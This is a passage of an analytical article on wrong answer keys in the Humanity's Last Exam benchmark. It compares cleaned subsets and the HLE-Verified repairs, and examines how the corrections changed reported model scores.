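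The tests in HLE-Verified, Alibaba's revision of the exam, roughly indicate how often models match a faulty key. The seven models that Zhai and colleagues list scored between 8% and 20% against the original key on questions whose problem or answer needed correction. Some of those questions had a correct key and a badly worded problem, so the match rate on wrong keys alone is probably lower. Even a 20% match rate would raise the ceiling for the whole exam only from 84.6% to 87.7%, which would not explain a score of 95%.

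### Smaller sets of checked questions

The easiest remedy is to discard doubtful questions, since nobody then has to work out the right answers. FutureHouse did this to produce HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a set of 149 questions. *Eigen-1* (2025), a paper on a system of cooperating AI agents, reports a score of 48.3% on the set, or 72 correct answers. Because the set is so small, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so it can't reliably distinguish two systems that score 5 points apart.

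Discarding questions also changes what the test measures. Correct answers that contradict published papers would probably have failed FutureHouse's checks, so a high score on the remaining questions is better evidence of skill at finding and reading papers than of unwritten laboratory knowledge.

CAIS and Scale AI have since made their own smaller version, HLE-Diamond. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, which the organisers cleaned and refined with help from research communities. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index of model ability and lists the original HLE among its legacy tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

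Scores on HLE-Diamond are not comparable with the 55.5% on HLE. The new set includes 272 questions with images, and Artificial Analysis marks models on all 1,000 questions even if they can't process images. Such a model receives only the text of those 272 questions, so it can't score above 72.8% unless it guesses some of the answers. This limit affects comparisons between models much as wrong answer keys do, although the two are unrelated.

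### HLE-Rolling

On Scale Labs' page for the exam, Phan and colleagues announced a release of HLE-Rolling dated 17 September 2026, a year after the organisers promised it. They describe a year of corrections based on internal checks, outside experts and community comments. They intend researchers to switch to it when leading models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which errors in the key prevent higher scores.

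Continuous revision lets the organisers correct an answer as soon as someone finds the evidence, without discarding the question. But a score is hard to interpret without the date of the version used, and researchers have to rerun older models to compare them with newer ones.

The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. This makes the effect of the corrections difficult to measure, because corrections would tend to raise scores while harder questions would lower them. The replacements also use up private questions that could have helped to detect memorised answers.

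Replacing easy questions can increase the share of wrong keys, for the same reason that the difficulty filter can. Suppose that 385 of 2,500 keys are wrong, and the organisers remove 500 questions because models answer them correctly. Nearly all of those have correct keys. If 15.4% of the 500 replacements have wrong keys, the exam gains 77 errors and its error rate rises to 18.5%. Corrections to other keys may have more than offset this, but the organisers would have to check the new questions at least as carefully as the old ones.

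### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues tried to check and repair all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts judged separately whether each question's problem, answer and rationale were valid. Several leading AI models then attempted each question eight times apiece, and a program compared their answers with the key. Reviewers inside the project examined both kinds of evidence and accepted a question unchanged only if its problem and answer both seemed sound. They accepted 668 questions this way.

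In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to each question that seemed fixable. They corrected the problem first, then the solution and then the answer, without changing what the question was meant to test. AI models suggested further repairs, and the internal experts chose one version or combined several. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain in the dataset, labeled "uncertain", with notes on why they are in doubt and what expertise is needed to resolve them.

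The last two groups together make up 73% of HLE, but not all of their answers are wrong. Many revised questions had a correct answer and a faulty rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score. Others needed a correction to the problem. For example, one chemistry question gave molecular masses that made it impossible to solve. The repair corrected the masses so that the unknown lipid fitted cardiolipin, a fat found in cell membranes, and the reviewers did not list the answer among the faults.

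The uncertain group is even weaker evidence of wrong answers. The researchers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought reviewers could settle disputes objectively. They generally placed doubtful questions from the humanities and other subjects in the uncertain group. A question could also go there because experts disagreed or nobody on the project knew the subject well enough.

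The published scores allow a rough count of the more serious faults. For five of the seven models, the gain on the whole text-only exam is about 26% of the gain on questions with a corrected problem or answer. This ratio would result if those questions made up 26% of the exam, or about 560 of the 2,158, and the rest stayed the same. That share is well above the organisers' 15.4%, though it includes questions whose wording was the only fault.

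The results for biology and medicine are closer to FutureHouse's than to the organisers'. Reviewers judged 38.2% of the answers invalid among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first stage. If these subjects had the same pass rate as the whole exam, about 28% of all biology and medicine answers would be wrong. In chemistry, 32.7% of the answers that did not pass were invalid or uncertain, which would be at most 24% of all chemistry answers under the same assumption. These estimates give FutureHouse some support, but the two audits are not fully independent, since both used AI systems to help find faults.

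### Scores after the repairs

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. Each model answered every question five times, and the table shows its average score in percent. The last two columns cover only questions with a corrected problem or answer.

| Model | Whole exam, before | Whole exam, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
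|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The researchers put the gains at 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on the corrected questions. The order of the models on the whole exam stayed the same, except that the repairs separated two models that had tied. Someone who used HLE only to pick the best of these models would have picked the same one with the faulty key. But the gaps between models changed, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 shrinking from 15.5 points to 11.8.

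The corrected questions were also easier than the others for most of the models. Assuming they make up 26% of the exam, Grok 4.1 got about 24% of the remaining questions right, compared with 43% of the corrected ones. For GPT-5.2, the figures are about 40% and 52%. Only Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both.

The difficulty filter could explain the large gains, since it let through easy questions if their keys were wrong. Once someone corrects the key, such a question is no longer hard. If so, the gains are a sign that the repairs worked.

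But the gains could also be large because the repairs moved the key towards the models' answers. The repair-stage prompt told a model to read earlier model responses and propose a correct answer, and another prompt told a model to act as "final adjudicator" between candidate repairs. Zhai and colleagues say that human experts made the final decisions and treated the models' output only as supporting evidence. Still, an expert may too readily accept a fluent solution to a difficult problem, as ContraCrow's reviewers seem to have done. Zhai and colleagues don't name the models that helped, so it's unclear whether any of them were later tested on the repaired exam.

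One published repair shows how correcting an answer could go wrong. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose text and a target model accept or reject it. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both parts. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips use different routines for drafting and checking, and these produce small rounding differences. The revised answer is exactly 1, which follows from the formula if both sets of probabilities are identical.

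The revised answer is right in theory, but the original describes what an engineer might observe in practice. The original answer may reflect the practical knowledge that the organisers say auditors overlook. A better repair might have been to specify in the question whether it was about the algorithm or a real machine.

Other repairs are easier to accept. A medical question described a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The revision changes the location of the damage from the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem, to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

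Zhai and colleagues also found that the models' confidence matched their accuracy much better after the repairs. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between the two, fell from 63 to 28. A wrong key can make a model look overconfident by marking a confident, correct answer wrong. But the error would also fall if the repairers had simply adopted the models' confident answers. The models' confidence on questions with faulty wording is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on which answer the key gives. On average, it rose by about 2 to 11 points after the repair.

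Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the project and builds some of the models tested, so the company's interest in the results is another reason for caution. The table does not obviously favour Qwen3-Max, whose gain of 34.3 points on the corrected questions is almost exactly the average for the seven models. The more general concern about models helping to write the key applies to every company's models.

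The paper's numbers also need a more careful check. The researchers report testing eight models, but the results table omits one, Qwen3.5-Plus. For six of the other seven, the text and the table give different whole-exam gains. DeepSeek-V3.2's gain is 10.8 points in the text and 11.5 in the table, both above the stated range of 7 to 10. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max have identical scores before the repairs, both on the whole exam and on the corrected questions, which may be a copying error. These discrepancies are too small to cast doubt on the overall gain, but they matter when comparing models a point or two apart.

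### Errors in another benchmark

Faulty marking can also make scores too high. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025), which introduced a checklist for tests in which AI agents carry out tasks, reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service. Some of the tasks are impossible by design, so the marking program counts an unchanged database as a success. This fault creates a minimum score that an agent can get without any ability, whereas the wrong keys in HLE mainly limit the maximum score.

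### Using models to find wrong keys

A strong model can help experts correct an answer key. When the model's answer differs from the key, the mistake may be in the human-written solution. If the model rarely fails, few answers differ, and experts have time to investigate each one.

This approach becomes more useful on HLE as models improve. If a model never matches a wrong key, the share of its apparent mistakes that are really errors in the key is

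*w* / (1 − score)

If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and a model never matches a wrong key, then wrong keys account for about 17% of its apparent mistakes when it scores 10%, 35% when it scores 55.5%, and 77% when it scores 80%. An expert could therefore look for wrong keys by checking the apparent mistakes of a high-scoring model. This would miss any question on which the model and the question's author made the same mistake, so somebody also has to check a sample of the answers on which they agree.
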